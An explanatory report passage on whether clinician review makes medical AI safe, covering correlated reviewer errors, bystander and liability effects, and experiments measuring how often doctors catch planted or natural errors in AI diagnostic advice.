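The rows with shared misses do not assume that either reviewer becomes less careful. Each still catches 60% of the errors overall, but some errors are harder to catch than others, and an error that one reviewer missed is more likely to be a hard one. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out this effect for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. For two equally good checkers, the rate at which both miss an error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across cases. In the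 example, that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so both reviewers miss an average of 12.5 of the 50 errors.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then running them on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, even though the students had worked separately. Two radiologists working separately may likewise both miss a faint bleed near the skull base.

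The table also omits correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose each reviewer does this to 2% of the 950 correct outputs, and neither undoes the other's mistakes. A single reviewer leaves 20 errors and adds 19, for a total of 39. Two independent reviewers leave 8 but add about 38, for a total of 46. Adding a second reviewer could therefore raise the number of errors even if that reviewer stays just as careful. A hospital might accept the increase if the added errors were mostly unnecessary tests and the missed ones were mostly untreated bleeds.

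### Errors with a common cause

A common-cause failure is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, lactate, a substance in the blood, often rises in sepsis. If a software fault stops lactate results from reaching the record, the hospital's sepsis score comes out too low for some patients. The nurse who checks the score against the chart finds nothing alarming. The doctor on the round reads the same chart, and the safety officer's dashboard takes its data from the same record, so all three checks depend on one data feed. A nurse who noticed that the patient was confused and breathing fast would have information that did not come from that feed.

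If all four layers rely on the manufacturer's evidence, they can all make the same mistake. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises Price's article, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned features of that hospital's environment instead of signs of disease. If a regulator, a hospital committee and a clinician had each trusted the results from the first hospital, they would all have been wrong for the same reason, and the committee's approval would have added little to the regulator's.

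Reviewers can also share blind spots. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. If a tool underrates the pain of older women from an ethnic minority, a second reviewer with the same training and assumptions as the first may well agree that the tool's output looks normal.

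Independence therefore depends more on what reviewers know than on how many there are. A hospital could have the second radiologist read the scan before seeing the software's marks or the first report. It could also measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients instead of relying on the vendor's figures. Both steps reduce the number of errors that everyone misses, even though neither makes anyone more skilled.

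### What people do when others are watching

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by John Darley and Bibb Latané, is the classic demonstration of diffusion of responsibility. Students at New York University each sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about college life with what they believed were one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them a student began to stammer, said he was having a seizure and asked for help.

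Among students who thought nobody else could hear the fit, 85% went to report it before it ended. The figure fell to 62% when students thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds for a lone listener to 166 seconds in the largest group. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were trembling when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right.

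These percentages describe individuals, but the victim needs only one person to act. If five real bystanders each had an independent 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The chance is 86% for two bystanders at 62% each, and 85% for one. On these figures, the loss of individual responsibility almost exactly cancels the gain from numbers, so four more bystanders barely change the chance that someone reports the seizure. That is still better than the last row of the table, where the extra person does net harm.

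Groups do not always perform so badly. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. Unlike the students, the bystanders could see one another, and a fight is harder to misread than a voice on an intercom. Neither situation is much like reading a long list of scans.

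Social loafing, the drop in effort when people pool their work, is closer to routine checking. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. When students believed one other person was shouting with them, they reached 82% of their solo effort, and when they believed five others were, they reached 74%, although each was actually shouting alone. Two years later, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when participants thought the experimenters could measure each person's noise separately.

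A hospital should record what each reviewer finds before they confer. If it knows only that the pair caught an error, either reviewer can leave the work to the other. Requiring a signature does not solve this problem. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the reviewer exercised effective oversight.

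*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported events. The study doesn't show how clinicians would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a colleague prevents automation bias.

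The political scientist Scott Sagan brought several of these problems together in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examines whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. Extra guards can share a weakness, since any of them may be working for a thief. They can shirk because others are on duty. Managers can also take risks they would have avoided without the extra protection.

Hospital managers might overcompensate by buying a less well tested tool because a doctor will check its output, or by allowing less time for each scan because software has already analysed it. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, found hints of the second problem in 64 public Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses. Contributors described or predicted managers turning expected time savings into heavier workloads while staff still had to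 check what the AI wrote. The evidence is thin, because only seven of the discussions were about AI documentation and the researchers could not verify who was writing. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would lead clinicians to catch a smaller share of errors just when the hospital had come to depend on their checks.

### Who takes the blame

Shared oversight also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

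With the sepsis score, a data scientist chose the threshold, a committee approved it, and the IT department decided whose phone would receive the alerts. A laboratory manager then replaced an analyser, and a nurse dismissed an alert. Each contributed something and has a reasonable excuse. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they had contributed and what they could have known and done, rather than hold the person at the top responsible for everything or blame the whole group equally.

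In practice, the person nearest to a failure may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. An indicator light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators thought the light meant the valve was closed, and their actions made the loss of coolant worse. They received much of the early blame, although the designers had given them a misleading light.

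Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They say that in the standard arrangement an AI makes a recommendation and the clinician's role may shrink to a "sense check", yet the clinician remains legally accountable for the decision. They are warning about how the law could work, not counting court cases. The scoping review of nursing AI found no report that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

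Blaming the wrong person is unfair and can weaken safety. If the nurse's employer disciplines her for dismissing the sepsis alert and closes the case, nobody may discover that the new analyser had doubled the false alarms. The manufacturer and the hospital also have less reason to spend money on fixing a fault if somebody else bears the consequences. Clinicians may protect themselves by following the AI even when they think it is wrong. The endocrinologist, for example, might order a needless biopsy because the AI flagged the thyroid as suspicious. Clinicians who do this would correct fewer of the errors they detect.

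### Can clinician review be the failsafe?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review cannot serve as a failsafe, a protection that still works when everything else has gone wrong. They note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but they call it a "fragile assumption" that people can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex software. They think this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

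Clinician review may not add safety if clinicians lack the time to do it properly. Clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day, according to *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*. If AI contributed to 200 of them and each proper check took two minutes, checking would take six hours and forty minutes a day. Hospitals won't schedule that much time, so clinicians will have to choose which outputs to check or skim them all.

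Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call much of this review symbolic. They propose treating AI as one input among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They argue from social theory, including Iris Marion Young's account of justice, and do not test the proposals.

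The liability proposal is the best fit for the crumple-zone problem because the organisation that pays for an error is one that can fix its cause. Community governance could bring in people who notice harms that clinicians overlook, but it would act too slowly to prevent an immediate error such as a wrong dose. Treating AI as one opinion among several would not make the other opinions independent if everyone saw the AI's output first.

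In a 2025 *Emory Law Journal* article, Price proposes dividing governance so that less of it falls to clinicians. Local governance needs expertise and staff, and a poorly funded hospital without them tends to pass the job to its clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review. The hospitals least able to monitor a tool therefore rely most on rushed individuals to catch its errors.

Sometimes no suitable clinician is available to check the AI's work. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does work a clinic would otherwise need an ophthalmologist to do. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the tool doesn't help clinics that lack one. As a long-term solution, he proposes that regulators require tests of how AI performs with minimal supervision, and that experts audit random samples once a product is in use.

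Random audits can estimate the AI's error rate, which no individual clinician can do, but they can't protect patients whose cases aren't audited. If auditors examine 100 of the 1,000 cases perfectly, they will find about five of the 50 errors, and the other 45 or so will reach patients. Price's long-term plan therefore works only if the AI is already safe enough without review of every case, which is why he wants developers to test it without that review.

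In the meantime, Price wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their role is. A clinician assigned to "oversee" a tool may assume the job is to explain its results kindly to patients, when the hospital is counting on them to check whether the results are accurate.

Van de Sande and his co-authors are more hopeful about review if the clinician meets their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical way to intervene. Meeting only some of these conditions may not be enough. A nurse who knows that an alert is wrong but is not allowed to cancel the order it triggers cannot protect the patient, and a consultant with full authority but only ten seconds to look may never notice the problem. According to Duke Health, the framework applies these conditions from a tool's purchase to its retirement, so the hospital would have to plan for review time before signing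 the contract.

Atiku and colleagues apply the same idea to one person and one task. They use the term "oversight asymmetry" for when a reviewer must check an output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. On the same afternoon, a doctor might be able to check a scribe's note properly but not a risk score. Linking each sentence of a note to its source would help a doctor who has time to follow the links, but it would not give the doctor that time.

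The four conditions leave out independence. A radiologist could meet all four and still miss the same faint bleed as the software because both rely on the same poor image. The scoping review of nursing AI lists independence as a requirement for effective control, and the two-reviewer calculation suggests that it should be one. Without independence, improving the other conditions helps each person catch more errors, but everyone may still miss the same hard ones.

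Neither supporters nor critics of clinician review think that a clinician's presence alone makes a tool safe. They differ mainly over whether ordinary hospitals can provide the conditions that review needs to work, and Price doubts that many can match wealthy centres such as Michigan or Harvard. On theory alone, the critics have the stronger case against relying on review as a failsafe, because a last defence has to work even on the busiest night with the least experienced doctor. Review may still be useful as one defence among several.

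### The case for keeping clinicians as the final check

The best reason to keep clinicians as a layer of oversight is that they can have information the AI lacks. They can see that the patient looks grey, or learn that she stopped taking her tablets last week. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* argues that AI cannot currently replace clinicians because of their interpretation of data, situational awareness and experience. Miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks are independent, and a check that uses information the AI lacks is closer to independent than a second look at the same chart.

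Clinicians also see the output before treatment starts, which a governance committee or regulator almost never does. Even a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors may catch nearly all of the absurd ones, such as a tenfold overdose in a drafted prescription, and those could cause much of the harm.

Disagreement between a clinician and an AI can be informative. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) treats it as more than a contest that one side must win. A disagreement can lead to a second scan or a question to the patient that neither the clinician nor the AI would have prompted alone, and a safety officer who collects such cases may find a pattern. If clinicians left the loop, the hospital would lose this source of reports. In the United States, no rule clearly requires a hospital to monitor either of the two example tools,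 so the hospital might have no replacement.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, directly challenges this case. It argues that where AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, human corrections are likely to make its performance worse, as Medical Economics reports. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and a health technology executive, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Their commercial interests are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't refute it.

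In the earlier example, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches 60% of them removes 30, and does net harm only by spoiling more than 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3%. If the AI improves until it makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer removes six, and does net harm by spoiling more than six of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.6%. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about what they change as the AI improves, and a clinician who keeps habits formed with a weaker version could go from helpful to harmful.

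The evidence for AI working alone comes largely from reasoning tasks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI has outperformed humans who had access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. A written test case typically gives the doctor and the AI the same facts, which removes the clinician's main advantage of having information the AI lacks. Its result is therefore weak evidence about an examination at the bedside.

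The case for a final check by a clinician varies with the tool. It is strong for the AI scribe, because the doctor can check the notes from memory. For the image reader, it depends on whether the radiologist forms a view of the scan before seeing the software's marks. For the sepsis score, it is strong if the nurse examines the patient and weak if she only rereads the chart the software used to compute the score.

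Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) propose asking how a human and an AI can make decisions safely as a team, instead of how to put a human in the loop. A hospital can answer that question only by measuring the two together. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how clinicians respond when the AI gives incorrect advice and when it withholds a recommendation. If the test also included correct outputs, it would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. Both are needed to calculate whether review adds safety.

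## Controlled experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers who know which of an AI's outputs are wrong can count how many of those errors clinicians catch. The 60% catch rate in the earlier two-reviewer calculation was hypothetical. Measured rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

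| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. If reviewers did as badly in clinical practice, about 27 of every 50 AI errors would remain after review by the most experienced group, and 40 after review by the least experienced.

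There are good reasons not to apply those numbers to hospital practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions if they had read them unaided. They would have got some wrong anyway, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories.

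*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false. On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it did in the mammography experiment, though with 30 readings per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Even without AI, readers reported something suspicious in more than a third of their readings of these scans, so the AI's errors involved anatomy that people also find confusing.

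*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which Sánchez reviews, studied cancers that the AI failed to mark, rather than false marks. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool missed ten people with the disease. At these rates, readers working alone would find about seven of them, and readers using the tool about four. The experiment was small and its test set had an unusually high share of errors, but the result is worrying because omission errors are the hardest for a hospital to count.

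### A biased model that displays its reasons

Clinicians might reject more bad advice if they could see what it was based on. American law relies on this idea. It exempts some decision support from device rules, but only if a professional can review the basis for each recommendation.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants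 also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Anyone who looked closely at the model's heatmap could have seen that it highlighted features of age, such as bone density, rather than the lungs.

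| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, prediction only | Change with prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes no benefit, and even an improvement at the top of the range would leave about a third of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model.

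The same figures give a rough break-even point for AI assistance. Suppose a share *p* of a tool's predictions mislead clinicians as badly as the biased model did, and the rest help as much as the standard one. The net change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*,

which turns negative once *p* passes about 20%. With heatmaps the break-even point is about 33%. The standard model was sometimes wrong too, so these are only guides, but they show why a tool with a moderate number of bad failures can leave clinicians worse off than no tool.

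Other experiments with explanations are no more encouraging. One review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did find a benefit, but the researchers used only correct advice, so an explanation that simply made clinicians trust the AI more would have improved their accuracy.

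Heatmaps may be a poor kind of explanation. They show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the clinician has to work out what that means. A sentence written by an AI scribe might be much easier to check if it is linked to the moment in the recording that supports it. Still, a company can meet the American exemption by displaying the basis for a recommendation, and these experiments give little reason to think that this alone helps clinicians reject bad recommendations.

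### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A radiologist can check a highlighted region in seconds, but checking a diagnosis that a language model has argued for in fluent prose may mean working out the diagnosis again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

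*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

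Three physicians who did not know each doctor's group then scored the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the tests proposed. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. Both groups had sound advice on half of the cases, so the difference on the three altered cases was presumably much larger than the average.

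One objection is that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias. Doctors might have gone wrong just as often after reading the same mistaken recommendation in a specialist's letter.

To test whether the AI label contributed to the drop, researchers would need another group of doctors who received identical wrong recommendations under the name of a human expert. If their scores also fell by 14 points, the harm would come from bad advice in general. If they fell by only six, the other eight points would be due to the AI label. A group with no advice would show how far wrong advice pushes doctors below their unaided level.

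In an older experiment with a design close to this one, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. That favours the objection, although the experiment predates ChatGPT, and doctors may trust AI more or less now than they did then.

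The doctors in Pakistan failed to catch the errors whatever the reason, so the objection matters less for oversight than it might seem. But it does affect how a hospital should respond. If wrong advice misleads people regardless of its source, warnings about computers address the wrong problem. A second opinion from a colleague would carry some of the same risk, because a confidently wrong colleague can also mislead the first doctor.

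### Trials in which AI errors did less damage

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult cases. The doctors wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The 53 in the AI group answered each case, read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. The other 44 had no AI or other reference material.

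Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. Of 69 initially correct answers, one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion (1.5%, 95% CI 0.04% to 7.9%).

That rate probably understates how often doctors abandon a right answer when the AI is wrong. The AI group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 answers, and about a quarter of the group's first answers were right, or around 70. The 69 therefore seem to include nearly every right first answer, and GPT-5's suggestion may have been right for most of them, since it was correct 77.1% of the time on its own. If GPT-5 was wrong equally often on these cases, only about 16 of the 69 doctors' answers were followed by a wrong suggestion, and one lost answer in 16 is 6%. AI-induced errors would still be uncommon, but the trial had few cases where one could have occurred.

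The more common mistake was rejecting correct advice. In 178 instances, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. As a result, doctors with GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-5 alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar gap. The 50 American physicians in the study scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources only, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These results support the view that human review can make a strong AI's output worse, at least on written cases. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that such cases contain curated information about a single diagnosis, so results on them cannot justify replacing doctors in practice.

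In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary practice, where clinicians seldom receive the facts in a tidy paragraph. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, voiced by a language model that answered only what the doctor asked. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform, updating its suggestions on screen as the conversation went on. In the other 120, the doctor had no help.

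After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation, though the researchers published their data and code.

The assistant was often wrong even though nobody had planted errors. To measure its influence, the researchers also ran it in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctor could not see it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not.

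The Madrid data suggest that most answers matching a wrong suggestion could be ordinary human error. The excess that might be due to the assistant was 17 points after adjustment, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be large or zero. Without the hidden assistant for comparison, a reader would have attributed all 29 errors to over-reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias.

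The 40% figure is also relevant to whether two safeguards fail independently. The doctor and the assistant worked from the same conversation and often reached the same wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern in software, where failures coincide because some cases are hard for everyone.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
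| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions, planted | Same readers with right suggestions | Correct ratings fell by 37 to 60 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 predictions from a biased model | Same clinicians without AI | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased model |
| Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors | 3 of 6 recommendations, planted | Other doctors with error-free AI | Scores fell by 14.0 points |
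| Bentegeac and colleagues | About 23% of cases, GPT-5's own errors | Other doctors without AI | Accuracy rose by 20.3 points |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Leading suggestion wrong in 98 of 260 consultations, the assistant's own errors | Consultations without AI | Accuracy rose by 12.3 points |

The experiments with the worst results mostly had high error rates, but whether the errors were planted or the model's own seems to matter at least as much. Researchers can plant an error in a case that the doctor would otherwise have solved, so the advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model's own errors tend to fall on hard cases. The nephrologists were right only a quarter of the time before they saw a suggestion, so wrong advice usually replaced one wrong answer with another.

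Hospitals need to know whether clinicians catch both a model's own errors and errors planted by researchers. The model's own errors resemble those a tool makes when working normally, while planted errors are more like those caused by a fault, such as a broken laboratory feed that lowers sepsis scores for patients who are plainly ill. Clinicians could do well with a tool for a year and still accept its obvious mistakes in the week the feed fails.

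Case difficulty also affects how much the assistant can help. In the Madrid experiment, it raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Some of this contrast is an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well doctors did without the assistant in the same experiment. Where unassisted doctors happened to do very well, assisted doctors had little room to do better. But a real effect is plausible, since a doctor who already has the right answer can only make it wrong by changing it.

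The studies also differed in how they presented the advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a suggested category while they were still looking at the image. The nephrologists saw a suggestion after they had answered, and the Pakistani doctors could ignore the recommendations. Bentegeac and colleagues think their fixed format may have encouraged people to deliberate, and that the comparison group's lack of other resources probably contributed to the gain. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the comparison group had conventional resources, and GPT-4 produced almost no gain.

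Whether a result looks like harm or benefit can depend on the comparison. Qazi and colleagues compared doctors using flawed AI with doctors using perfect AI, so the first group was likely to score lower. They had no group without AI, which might have scored lower still. Bentegeac and colleagues report that in another trial by Qazi's group, set in a lower-middle-income country, doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without. The cases in the two trials may not be comparable, but the doctors given flawed AI scored 73.3% with half the advice wrong, well above the 42.6% scored without AI.

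Experiments that include an unaided baseline show that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they are alone. Jabbour and colleagues found this effect, and Liu and colleagues cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

### Training, first opinions and warnings

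Hospitals are most likely to choose training, but there is little evidence on whether it works. The doctors in the Pakistan trial were still misled by planted errors after twenty hours of it. Because they had all taken the course, Sánchez notes, the result cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to training or no training and giving both groups the same flawed advice. Until someone does, the closest evidence is Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, where training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

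Another approach is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. Liu and colleagues propose a supervision method called DEFT-AI, in which trainees must state their diagnostic reasoning first, but they did not test whether trainees then catch more errors. In the nephrology trial, every doctor in the AI group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and there were few AI-induced errors, but the trial had no comparison group that saw the suggestion first.

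That trial also suggests two drawbacks of having doctors answer first. Doctors who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which could be why they left 93 wrong answers uncorrected when GPT-5 had the right one. The AI group's first answers were also less accurate. Before seeing any suggestion, these doctors were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who never had AI, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. One possible explanation is that people try less hard on a first answer when they know they can revise it. If so, when a hospital requires an independent first reading, doctors might rush it.

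The third remedy is to tell clinicians how far to trust each output. In the RSNA release, Dratsch suggested displaying the system's confidence and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. A confidence display can direct attention to the outputs that need it, whereas training encourages equal suspicion of all of them.

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning with 72 doctors who had all received AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set general expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number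 and a traffic-light colour.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). Of the remedies discussed here, this is the only one with a statistically significant benefit in a randomised trial where some of the advice was wrong. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and because doctors got both cues or neither, it is unclear from the trial which cue helped. The case-specific rating seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations.

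The rating displayed with each recommendation was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Human reviewers with this AI second reader therefore did better than those who relied on human review alone. Trained doctors could evidently use their knowledge better when the rating marked which recommendations to doubt than when they had to pick out the bad ones themselves.

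This weakens the case for purely human review, but the trial made errors easier for the warning models to detect, because the researchers planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations and left the other three models unaltered. On a naturally hard case, all four models might make the same mistake, as doctor and assistant often did in Madrid. The light would then be green on a wrong recommendation, and the doctor might check it less carefully than with no light. A fair test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report how often the warning missed them.

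A hospital that adopted such a warning would also have to oversee a second tool and check whether its ratings were still accurate after a vendor updated one of the models.

### What written and simulated cases leave out

Errors are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. A radiologist who sees an error in one of every 200 cases may stop expecting them. Participants who see one in every two or three cases have reason to become suspicious. Clinicians could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in practice than they do in experiments. Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones would require impractically many cases. At one error in 200, showing each radiologist 12 errors would take 2,400 mammograms.

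Disease is also unnaturally common in test sets. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how this affects radiologists, using equal numbers of cancers and healthy examinations. Ordinary screening finds about five cancers in 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in half the images faces a different task from one who has already seen 150 normal images that morning.

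These experiments barely test the effect of fatigue. The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the Madrid doctors worked from home, in a quiet room, with a headset. Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the assistant helped less when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours. The estimate was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and a few simulated patients in an evening are less tiring than a night shift.

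The participants also made their decisions alone, so these experiments cannot show whether a team would catch errors that one doctor misses, or whether a colleague's presence would make the doctor less careful.

These experiments may also underrate clinicians, who in practice have information the AI lacks. Written cases remove that advantage, and simulated patients restore little of it. They can answer questions but cannot wince when the doctor presses on the abdomen. Cusacovich and colleagues list pain, anxiety and nonverbal cues among the things their virtual patients could not reproduce.

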